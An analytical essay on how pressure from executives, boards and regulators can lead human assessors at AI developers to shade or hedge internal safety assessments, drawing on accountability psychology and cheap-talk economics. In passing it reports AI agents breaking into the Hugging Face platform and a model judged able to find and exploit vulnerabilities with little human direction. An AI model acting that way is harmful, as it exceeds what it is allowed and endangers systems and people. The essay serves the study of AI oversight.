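# How accountability to boards and regulators shapes AI developers' internal safety assessments

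## Who writes AI safety assessments and who reads them

The companies that build the most capable AI models also judge how dangerous those models are. Before a release, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind test whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent this. An internal safety assessment is the developer's own judgment, based on these tests, of how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards suffice. Assessors are the staff who run the tests or write the judgment.

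Assessors write for people with power over them or their employer. Executives usually want to release the model. Directors answer for the company as a whole, regulators can penalise it, and journalists and customers read what it publishes. *Accountability* is a person's expectation that they will have to explain and justify a judgment to someone who can reward or penalise them. The *audience* is the person or body an assessor expects to answer to. One assessor can have several audiences with conflicting preferences. For example, a finding that annoys an executive before a launch may be what a regulator wants to see on file afterwards.

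### The documents

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, now in version 3.4), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The central part of a framework is its list of thresholds, the capability levels at which the company must provide stronger protection. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In 2025, OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. In August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging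 Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

A *system card* is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. A *Risk Report* is Anthropic's assessment of the overall risk from its models, introduced in February 2026. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than at each launch, and aims to make them more thorough than its system cards. It must also explain in each one whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

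OpenAI's assessors also produce two internal papers for each decision. The Capabilities Report holds test results and anything that affects how to read them. The Safeguards Report covers each way severe harm could occur, the protections against it, and the risk that remains. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its ideal is the *safety case*, a full evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

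Alongside its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI keeps a *Frontier Governance Framework* for a different reader. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May as an account of how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union. The two texts share much of their wording, and the top cybersecurity tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. However, they set different thresholds for harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI states openly that the definitions may differ, but "severe" therefore has no fixed meaning across its documents.

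### From test result to release

Someone first has to decide whether a model needs an assessment. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Under the framework OpenAI published the next day, doubtful cases go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. Release is also no longer the only checkpoint. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has separate sections on safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

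The evaluation team then runs the tests. Scores depend on elicitation, or how hard the testers try to draw an ability out of the model. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest the model may have reached a capability level. This makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results, although the final decision still rests on "holistic judgment".

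At Anthropic, subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company may revise the text in response. Executives and directors receive this criticism with the report, so they can read objections that the final wording may have softened. Anthropic has not promised to publish those objections.

OpenAI's framework does not name a role responsible for drafting the Capabilities Report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. That summer the company also put its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.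 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the merger as a way to give safety engineers an earlier say in design and launch decisions. It may well do that, but it also means that the assessors' reporting line includes an executive who is responsible for research too.

The *threshold determination* is the formal decision on whether a model has reached a capability level named in the safety framework. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes this decision. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. A deep dive takes time, so it is the group's main means of delay. After receiving the Safeguards Report, the group recommends release, further testing, or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. The framework commits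 them to making recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" so long as these still reduce the risk of severe harm. An assessor writing for the group therefore knows something about its preferences before starting.

OpenAI made a determination of this kind public on September 1, 2026, when it designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had earlier thought Astra might reach the threshold. After more evidence and tests, it now believed that the model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and turn them into working attacks with little human direction. It is appropriate to state this as a belief because no single test score can settle the question.

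At Anthropic, a single official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments and makes the judgment calls on what the policy means, which leaves a lot to interpret. For example, a model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and finds it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier AI research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

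Few developers have such an officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Only Anthropic documented a role like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role, and Google DeepMind is not among these four. Most frameworks also left unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, so for much of the industry an outsider cannot work out even the official version of this chain.

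The assessment then goes to the chief executive. At OpenAI, the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes all final decisions and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. Anthropic's directors usually learn of the decision after those two have approved the report, while OpenAI's board can reverse its leadership's decisions.

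The public gets a separate version of the assessment. Anthropic gives the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to all regular-clearance staff. It then publishes a version from which it may remove material for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, and it discloses where it has done so. OpenAI may redact or summarise its results before publication. People who may have had no part in the testing can therefore edit an assessment even after the final decision.

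### One finding, written three ways

A *candid assessment* is a report that states what the assessor believes, how sure they are, and what would change their mind. *Shading* means adjusting a stated risk towards the answer the audience prefers. *Hedging* means using vaguer wording or ratings than the assessor's beliefs justify, so that no outcome can prove the assessor wrong.

In a hypothetical evaluation, a team tests whether a model can break into 40 simulated company networks. The team has agreed beforehand that 15 break-ins would indicate High capability. The model breaks into 14, and its score is still rising with each improvement to its tools when time runs out. The assessor privately estimates a 65% chance that the model has reached the threshold.

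A candid report might read:

> The model broke into 14 of 40 networks, one short of our indicator, and was still improving when we stopped. I think it has probably reached the High threshold (about 65%). If two more weeks of work on its tools brought no further gain, I would lower my estimate to below 30%.

An assessor who shades the finding for an executive with a launch planned might write:

> The model broke into 14 of 40 networks, below our indicator of 15. We consider it unlikely (about 20%) that the model has reached the High threshold.

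And a hedged version:

> The model shows notable but uneven cyber capability. Its results approached our indicator, and we cannot rule out somewhat higher performance with further elicitation. Continued monitoring is appropriate.

The shaded text misstates the assessor's belief and omits the rising scores, which were the best reason to doubt the result. But it contains a number, so someone could collect twenty such estimates, compare them with later evidence and find that the writer was always too low. Nobody could show the hedged text to be wrong this way, because nothing in it is false. Its writer can point to the warning if criminals misuse the model a month later, and will not have raised an alarm if nothing happens. Meanwhile, an executive who wants to launch can read the same text as permission.

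Assessors can also shade their estimates towards caution. An assessor who mainly fears blame after an accident might report 90% instead of 65%, which would also mislead a regulator who took the figure at face value.

Cautious wording is sometimes more than hedging. "We cannot rule it out" commits a writer to very little if nothing follows from it, but it has consequences if the developer must then treat the model as over a threshold. OpenAI reports that it has treated models this way when it could not rule out that they had reached a threshold, even without direct evidence.

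These changes can happen without anyone ordering them. A manager may soften a candid draft, or the assessor may write a softer version from the start because they expect the manager to ask for it, and the finished documents would look the same.

### What outsiders can see

All three definitions depend on what the assessor believed, which the published text does not establish. Outsiders see the final document but rarely the draft. Anthropic described its published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as the "external-facing version" of the one it had prepared. Developers have good reasons to withhold some material, such as details that would help an attacker, but someone who reads only the public text has little way to tell whether a cut was necessary or just convenient for the developer.

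Even employees cannot always tell whether their company has kept its safety commitments. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through.

Legal powers have not quickly given regulators access to internal files either. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. Passages of the complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* allege that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.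 No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and will keep sharing information with the attorney general's office.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same day, names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. An *embedded assessment* is a review by independent evaluators who get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Whether this programme meets that description is disputed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such reviews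 exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access. Access to Slack matters a good deal here because internal messages are where one would expect to find a colleague asking for softer wording in an assessment.

Most evidence about distortion therefore has to be indirect. Former employees can testify, but people who leave in protest are not a representative sample, and many of them saw only part of the process. Experimenters can randomly assign people to write for different audiences and compare the results, which no company's records allow, but their volunteers have no career or shares at stake. Auditing, banking and aviation have long records of reports that can be checked against later events. AI developers have only a few years of comparable records, and the catastrophes their assessors are trying to judge have not happened.

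## How people change their judgments when they must answer to someone

Since the 1970s, psychologists have randomly assigned people to make judgments either anonymously or expecting to have to justify them, and have compared the answers. None of the experiments in this section involved staff of AI developers, so applying the results to the people who assess safety there is an inference.

### Three responses to an audience

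In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed the social contingency model. He assumed that people like to make up their minds with little effort and want to avoid the disapproval of those they answer to. In his model, how they try to do both depends on whether they know what their audience thinks and whether they have already taken a position.

People who know the views of the audience they must answer to, and have not yet committed to a position, adopt those views. This saves them the work of weighing the arguments. People who do not know the audience's views cannot do this, so they try to imagine what a critic might say and prepare for it. Tetlock called this preemptive self-criticism. People who have already committed to a position would look weak if they gave way, so they look for reasons why they were right, which he called defensive bolstering.

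Tetlock wanted the model to explain results that seemed to contradict each other. In his earlier experiments, accountable people relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident. But other researchers had found that negotiators who must justify a deal to their own side have more trouble reaching a compromise. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision makers put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board of directors. In the model, these are responses to different situations, but people can also combine them, for example by guessing at the audience's view, moving towards it, and still preparing for objections.

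### The 1989 experiment

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested all three responses together. They asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, capital punishment, a nuclear weapons freeze, and tuition at the University of California.

The experimenters promised one group complete anonymity. Its members used a code number instead of a name, and were told that researchers at another institution would analyse their answers. Everyone else expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The experimenters told some of them nothing about this person's politics, and told others that the person was either consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

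Half the participants wrote down their private thoughts on the issues before rating the policies, and the other half rated the policies first. Both groups knew about the audience before they rated anything.

The ratings used seven-point scales such as unfair to fair, and a higher average meant a more liberal opinion. Two coders also scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. A participant who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, while one who felt torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. Higher scores required relating such considerations to each other.

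| Expected audience | Opinion, thoughts written first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Opinion, rating given first | Complexity, rating given first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 4.80 | 1.56 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 4.67 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal partner gave opinions about 0.7 points more liberal than the anonymous group's, and those expecting a conservative partner gave opinions about 0.4 points more conservative. Most participants leaned liberal, and Tetlock and colleagues suspect this made them less willing to move to the right.

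When people had to answer to an audience whose views they didn't know, the complexity score of their writing rose from 1.56 to 2.05. The difference is statistically clear, but a score of 2 is still below the level at which a writer plainly recognises two sides of an issue. People who thought harder often did little more than add a qualification.

Participants who had already given their ratings wrote simpler thoughts if they were accountable than if they were anonymous. Anonymous participants wrote thoughts of about the same complexity whether they gave their ratings before or after writing, so people became defensive only when they had both committed to a rating and were accountable to an audience.

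Only people who had time to think before giving their ratings moved significantly towards the audience's view. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected people to conform quickly and almost automatically. They concluded that participants had tried to see the issues as their partner would, and had taken some of that perspective into their own view. If so, time to reflect does not protect people from the influence of a known audience, and may even strengthen it. AI assessors usually have weeks to reflect, so they may be open to the same influence.

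Temperament made little difference. Participants who scored high on social anxiety were no more likely than others to shift their opinions.

### Whether people change their beliefs or only their answers

A confidential survey could reveal that an assessor who reported 20% to please the chief executive has a private estimate of 65%. It would not detect a problem if the assessor had spent a month thinking about the chief executive's arguments and come to believe 20%. The report would then count as candid, even though its audience had still distorted it.

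The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues offers some evidence on whether people change their minds or only their answers, because participants' ratings went to the discussion partner while their written thoughts stayed confidential. The thoughts also shifted toward the partner's expected views. People expecting a liberal partner listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, and those expecting a conservative listed 1.49 and 0.93. Controlling statistically for these thoughts reduced the audience's effect on the ratings but did not eliminate it. The obvious reading is that people partly persuaded themselves and partly just said what they thought their partner would like to hear.

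The proportions are uncertain. A count of zero to five thoughts is a crude measure of belief, so some of the remaining effect may be a change of mind that the count missed. The count may also overstate changes of mind, because people who expect a conversation may write down arguments they plan to use but don't believe.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found a clearer way to separate thinking from cautious answering. They studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the predictions people make from good evidence. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also learned that he was cheerful, or that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these facts useless for predicting grades. The researchers told participants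 to answer 3.0, roughly the university average, if they thought they had nothing useful to go on.

Anonymous participants who knew only the study hours predicted grades that were, on average, 0.58 grade points from 3.0. Adding irrelevant facts reduced this distance to 0.32. Among participants who expected a taped interview about their judgments, adding those facts reduced it from 0.62 to 0.11, so they had almost stopped using the study hours, the only useful fact they had.

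Caution alone does not explain this result. Predictions near the average are easy to defend, but cautious people would have stayed close to 3.0 whatever the evidence. Accountable people were as bold as the anonymous group when they knew only the study hours, and bolder (0.78 against 0.67) when they had further relevant evidence, such as that Robert enjoyed intellectual activities. The same pattern appeared in a second task, judging whether a therapy patient was likely to be a child abuser. The participants' notes also show that they tried hard to draw conclusions from irrelevant details. One took the fact that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and therefore of poor grades.

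Another of Tetlock's experiments also supports this, as accountable people remembered the evidence in a legal case better. Careful wording cannot improve someone's memory, so accountability must have changed how they read the case.

Accountability therefore does change thinking, at least some of the time, but more thinking is not always better thinking. Tetlock and Boettger conclude that it made people use more of the information without making them better judges of its usefulness. A safety assessment offers plenty of scope for this. An assessor who has one alarming result, and expects to answer questions about everything in a long report, might let a pile of uninformative results weaken the alarming one. (Poor performance on a closely related test is a different matter, and should lower the estimate.)

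### When accountability improves judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or makes bias worse. They found that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know the audience's views. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how people reach their judgments, know the subject reasonably well, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

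*Unknown views* are desirable because people can't copy views they don't know. The 1989 experiment supports this condition more directly than the others.

An audience's *interest in accuracy* affects what people try to be good at. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, give the example of forecasters whose audience rewards funny explanations. These forecasters would get better at writing jokes without improving their forecasts. An emphasis on accuracy may also help people judge independently even when they know their audience's views. Quinn and Schlenker (2002), in *Can Accountability Produce Independence?*, found that people whose goal was to be accurate resisted conforming to their audience.

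An *interest in process* is desirable because people who must explain their reasoning have to examine it. People who answer only for results may instead become anxious about being wrong and stick with an earlier decision in the hope that it will still work out. The evidence on this condition has changed since 1999.

The audience's knowledge of the subject determines which objections people expect. They have little reason to prepare for a criticism the audience could never think of, and a writer can more safely leave out an awkward fact if no reader knows to ask for it.

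The legitimacy of a question affects whether people cooperate. If they think it is intrusive or none of the questioner's business, they may resent it and say as little as they can.

People who learn early that they must justify their judgment can weigh the evidence differently while they are still reading it. Once they have reached a conclusion, the easiest way to prepare for questions is to collect arguments for it. But participants in the 1989 study who gave their ratings first knew about the audience all along and still became defensive. Early notice seems to help only if people also have time to think before they commit themselves.

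These conditions encourage careful thought, but the grade predictions show that careful thought can go wrong. Even an ideal audience would need to help people separate good evidence from irrelevant detail.

### Process and outcome accountability

*Process accountability* means having to justify how one reached a judgment, regardless of whether it proved right, while *outcome accountability* means having to answer only for whether it proved right. Psychologists long preferred process accountability. Chang and colleagues list experiments in which outcome accountability made people keep spending on failing projects or think in less complex ways. But these experiments mostly lasted a single session and used tasks whose right answers the researchers already knew.

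Chang and colleagues compared the two over ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to one of three regimes. There were up to 137 questions, including whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015 and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June. Some participants worked alone and others in teams, and most had received the same training in good forecasting practice.

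The organisers judged the outcome group only on accuracy. They judged the process group on a score out of 100. Half of the score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of each forecaster's written reasoning. They judged a hybrid group equally on accuracy and process.

The Brier score measured accuracy by adding up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs is off by 0.25 on the event occurring and by 0.25 on it not occurring, for a score of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

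When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The gap between typical individuals was much smaller, about 0.02. It was absent on early questions and grew as the tournament went on, which suggests that people who were accountable for results learned more from them.

Having to justify their reasoning made people in the process group more persuasive. Their comments led readers to change their forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. But these changes improved accuracy no more than changes prompted by anyone else's comments, and the process group's own forecasts were slightly worse.

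Some of the outcome group's advantage may come from feedback, because it received accuracy scores throughout, while the process group learned how each question turned out but got its detailed accuracy scores only at the end. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a better definition of good process might also have eliminated that advantage.

The researchers also report that forecasters with no accountability did much worse than an outcome-accountable group (0.411 against 0.282, where lower is better). This evidence is weaker because the unaccountable forecasters got no training or feedback, and the researchers warn that the two groups were not well matched. In a separate comparison, training made no difference to accuracy, but no similar comparison rules out an effect of feedback.

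Developers would find it hard to hold their assessors to outcomes, because a safety assessment may never get a clear answer, whereas the tournament produced well over a hundred in ten months. If a company releases a model and no catastrophe follows, that outcome is consistent with both a 1% and a 10% estimate of the risk. Some smaller predictions do resolve quickly, such as whether two more weeks of work on a model's tools will raise its test score. For the judgments with the highest stakes, however, assessors mostly answer for their process, and reviewers have to remember that a persuasive report can still be inaccurate.

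### How well the findings hold

Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and Schillemans systematically reviewed the experimental literature in *Lessons for Public Administration from Five Decades of Experimental and Behavioral Research*. They selected 211 studies, containing 266 experiments, from 6,559 records, according to the review's supplement (Aleksovska, 2019). The participants ranged from auditors judging the risk of fraud to consumers choosing products.

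So many experiments make it hard to doubt that audiences affect judgment, but they do not show that accountability generally improves it. The same list includes a study that used accountability to reduce bias in audits and several that Hall (2015) cites as examples of harm. The harms Hall describes include more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Lerner (2003) likewise holds that a theory has to predict when accountability does harm, as well as when it helps or has no effect.

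The evidence for the particular conditions is weaker than the evidence for the general effect. The conditions come from comparing many separate experiments, and none of the experiments described here varied all of them together. The older studies were also small by current standards. Tetlock and Boettger had ten people in each group, and the 1989 opinion experiment had about forty. Both were published long before psychologists began registering their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as an expected one. The conditions are therefore a reasonable guide to what might go wrong, but a poor basis for predicting how large the problems would be.

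### An assessor whose chief executive wants to release

Suppose a chief executive plans to launch a new model next month. The assessor's last report, which found the previous model well below the High threshold for cybersecurity, is already public. We can only infer how far this situation meets the conditions.

Everyone in the company can see which answer would be convenient for the chief executive. But participants in the 1989 experiment knew what their partner believed about the question itself, whereas the assessor knows what the chief executive wants to do. A chief executive may be eager to launch without having an opinion on what 14 break-ins out of 40 imply. The assessor may be able to use the uncertainty about that opinion, but the experiments do not show whether it would be enough to prevent conformity.

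Publishing an assessment adds readers whose views are harder to predict, which should encourage some self-criticism. But it also adds readers who would plainly welcome a finding of danger, which puts the assessor between two camps. In *Coping With Accountability Cross-Pressures*, Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) distinguish laborious attempts at a complex compromise from low-effort evasion in response to such cross-pressure. A hedged report would be a natural form of evasion, because it gives neither side much to object to.

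The chief executive has good reasons to care about accuracy, including the damage a serious accident would do to the company. But a delay costs money this month, while a danger the assessor missed may never come to light. The chief executive could explicitly ask for the most accurate answer, and Quinn and Schlenker's result suggests that this might help. However, I expect assessors to give more weight to what happened to the last colleague who delayed a launch than to that request.

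OpenAI and Anthropic show an interest in process by requiring documents and internal reviews. An executive with a launch date may skip these and ask only whether the model is over the threshold. Someone who asks for a particular answer is not holding the assessor accountable for either process or outcomes, as psychologists use those terms.

An assessor's readers differ widely in what they know. A colleague who has run similar tests would ask whether the score was still rising when time ran out. The chief executive might not, and members of the public cannot ask about a result that the published version leaves out. Close colleagues therefore probably give the assessor the strongest reason to anticipate technical objections.

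Legitimacy is the easiest condition to meet, because the chief executive has to make the decision and is entitled to know the reasons for the assessment. The assessor may not think outside critics are entitled to those reasons, especially critics who seem to have made up their minds about the company.

The assessor also has early notice, but may want to defend the last public report. If the new model is far more capable, readers may wonder whether that report understated the risk, which gives the assessor a motive to find this model safe as well. If that report had exaggerated the danger, the assessor would have a motive to find the new model dangerous too. The pressure is weaker than in the experiment in one respect, because the assessor can say, often truthfully, that the new model is different. The assessor can't say this as easily about test methods that both reports used, so defensiveness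 may appear first in judgments of those methods.

Some prior commitments are harmless. A team that sets its indicator score before testing has committed to a standard rather than a conclusion, and defending that standard later may help it resist pressure.

Low-stakes experiments can support only part of this argument. Their participants faced a short conversation with a stranger, while an assessor may have a salary, company shares and friendships to lose, which could make conformity much stronger. But an assessor who thinks a mistake could kill people has a far better reason to be accurate than a student predicting another student's grades. Test results also limit what an assessor can plausibly say, while participants giving their opinions on capital punishment had no such constraint.

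Experiments with professionals help a little. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, put advertising-agency staff through a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found effects that differed considerably from those in the laboratory. Accountability could push staff towards information acceptable to the people they answered to, and did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information. Professional internal auditors, who have also been studied in experiments, are in a position closer still to the assessor's. Neither kind of study shows how to convert a shift of 0.7 points on an opinion scale into percentage points of risk in a safety report.

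## Why a writer with a stake in the decision gives vague reports

Economists have modelled what happens when a writer has a stake in the reader's decision. They assume that both people reason perfectly and know each other's interests, then work out which reports the reader could believe. Information gets lost in these models even if nobody is dishonest or careless. Economists did not develop the models for AI companies, so applying them to safety reports is an inference.

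### Why only a few messages are credible

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a writer who knows something that a reader needs for a decision. The writer's report is "cheap talk", meaning that it costs nothing to send and the reader can't check it. They showed that if the two want somewhat different decisions, the writer can credibly convey only which of a few ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist, but the theorem itself is correct.)

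Suppose an assessor knows the risk from a new model, a number *r* between 0 and 1, and reports to a director who initially thinks every value equally likely. The director wants an estimate *a* as close to *r* as possible, so the director's loss is (*a* − *r*)². The assessor wants the director's estimate to be 0.05 too low, perhaps because declaring that the model has crossed a risk threshold would delay its launch, so the assessor's loss is (*a* − (*r* − 0.05))². The director knows about this bias.

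The director can't rely on exact figures from an assessor with a stake in the decision. If the director took them at face value, an assessor whose estimate was 0.65 would write 0.60. The director would expect this and add 0.05 back, so the assessor would write 0.55 instead, and so on.

Broad categories can keep the assessor truthful, because moving down a whole category would lower the director's estimate by more than the assessor wants. The director's best response to "low" or "medium" is to assume the midpoint of the range that the word covers. An assessor whose *r* falls on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two words, or else assessors just to one side would switch. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives this condition in general form.

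Call the boundary *x*, the width of the range below it *L*, and the width of the range above it *U*. The midpoints are *x* − *L*/2 and *x* + *U*/2. The assessor's preferred estimate, *x* − 0.05, has to lie halfway between them:

*x* + (*U* − *L*)/4 = *x* − 0.05, so *L* − *U* = 0.2.

Each range must therefore be 0.2 wider than the one above it. Three ranges with widths *w*, *w* − 0.2 and *w* − 0.4 add up to 1 if *w* is about 0.53. "Low" then covers 0 to 0.53, "medium" 0.53 to 0.87, and "high" 0.87 to 1. Four ranges would need widths of 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05. A width can't be negative, so there can be at most three ranges.

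The director estimates 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93, depending on which of the three words the assessor uses. An assessor whose own estimate is 0.65 wants the director's to be 0.60. The assessor says "medium" because it leads the director to estimate 0.70, which is closer to 0.60 than either of the other two estimates.

"Low" is the broadest message because the assessor is always tempted to go lower, which means that reassuring words carry less information than alarming ones. The same calculation for other biases gives:

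| Bias | Most messages possible | Range of the lowest message | Reader's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.29 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.) With two messages and a bias of *b*, the upper range has a width of (1 − 4*b*)/2, which reaches zero at *b* = 0.25. At that bias or above, the director learns nothing from the report. Reports can convey more information when the writer's and director's interests are closer, which is also why some economists think a board can learn more by monitoring its managers less.

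The assessor doesn't gain from being vague. The director interprets the words correctly, so the estimates are right on average, and the assessor never gets the lower average they wanted. With a bias of 0.05, the director's typical error is 0.13, more than twice the bias that causes it. Both would do better if the assessor could commit to reporting exact figures, since the director's estimate would then always be just 0.05 away from the one the assessor prefers. But the director has no reason to believe such a promise, because the assessor will want to break it after seeing the results.

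The resulting report could look identical to a hedged one, but this assessor is vague only because the director wouldn't believe anything more precise.

A detailed report can also convey very little. The model limits how many different responses a report can produce, but not its wording. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments and theory, point out that everyone in an extreme range might claim the most extreme value. In this example, every assessor below 0.53 could write "0% risk". Nearly all of them would be lying, and a director who knew the pattern would still settle on 0.27.

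The exact cut-offs depend on the assumptions of evenly spread risk and squared losses. A more important assumption is that the assessor's preferred estimate rises with the true risk. An assessor who wanted the lowest possible estimate regardless of the facts, perhaps because they cared only about launching, could convey nothing, as Sobel shows for cheap talk in general. Staff who want a launch but also fear a catastrophe can tell a director something. It is also always possible that the director ignores the reports and the assessor, knowing this, puts nothing useful in them, even if the two want exactly the same thing.

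### What people do in the laboratory

Volunteers who play this game for money communicate more than the theory predicts. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai and Wang in which the sender learned one of five numbers and the receiver had to act on the sender's message. Senders told the truth more often than they would have if they cared only about the money, and receivers trusted them more than they should have. Communication still got worse as the players' interests diverged, which is what Crawford and Sobel predict.

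The extra honesty did not raise average earnings, which stayed close to the theoretical level. In an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers could make unverifiable claims about an asset's quality, and buyers often believed overoptimistic claims and paid too much. Readers of safety reports may make the same mistake if they assume that most assessors are honest and take every "low" literally.

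Professional norms can help readers decode a biased report. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whose model Blume and colleagues also cover, assume that lying hurts a writer more the further the claim is from the truth, and that the scale has no upper limit. Writers then exaggerate by a predictable amount, so sophisticated readers can work out the exact truth, but naive readers are deceived. At an AI developer, close colleagues might know that a particular team's "moderate" means something fairly serious, while the public would have no way to know.

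A second adviser could also help. Krishna and Morgan found that a reader can sometimes get the whole truth from two informed but biased advisers by responding to disagreement in a way that hurts both. Battaglini later objected that when the question concerns a single quantity, such as one overall risk figure, this method relies on implausible beliefs about what a disagreement means. His solution works when the question has several dimensions, because each adviser may share the reader's interests on a different one.

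### Why silence should count as bad news

A test log is much easier to check than a risk estimate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into cheap talk models and models, starting with Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), in which writers can withhold evidence but can't falsify it.

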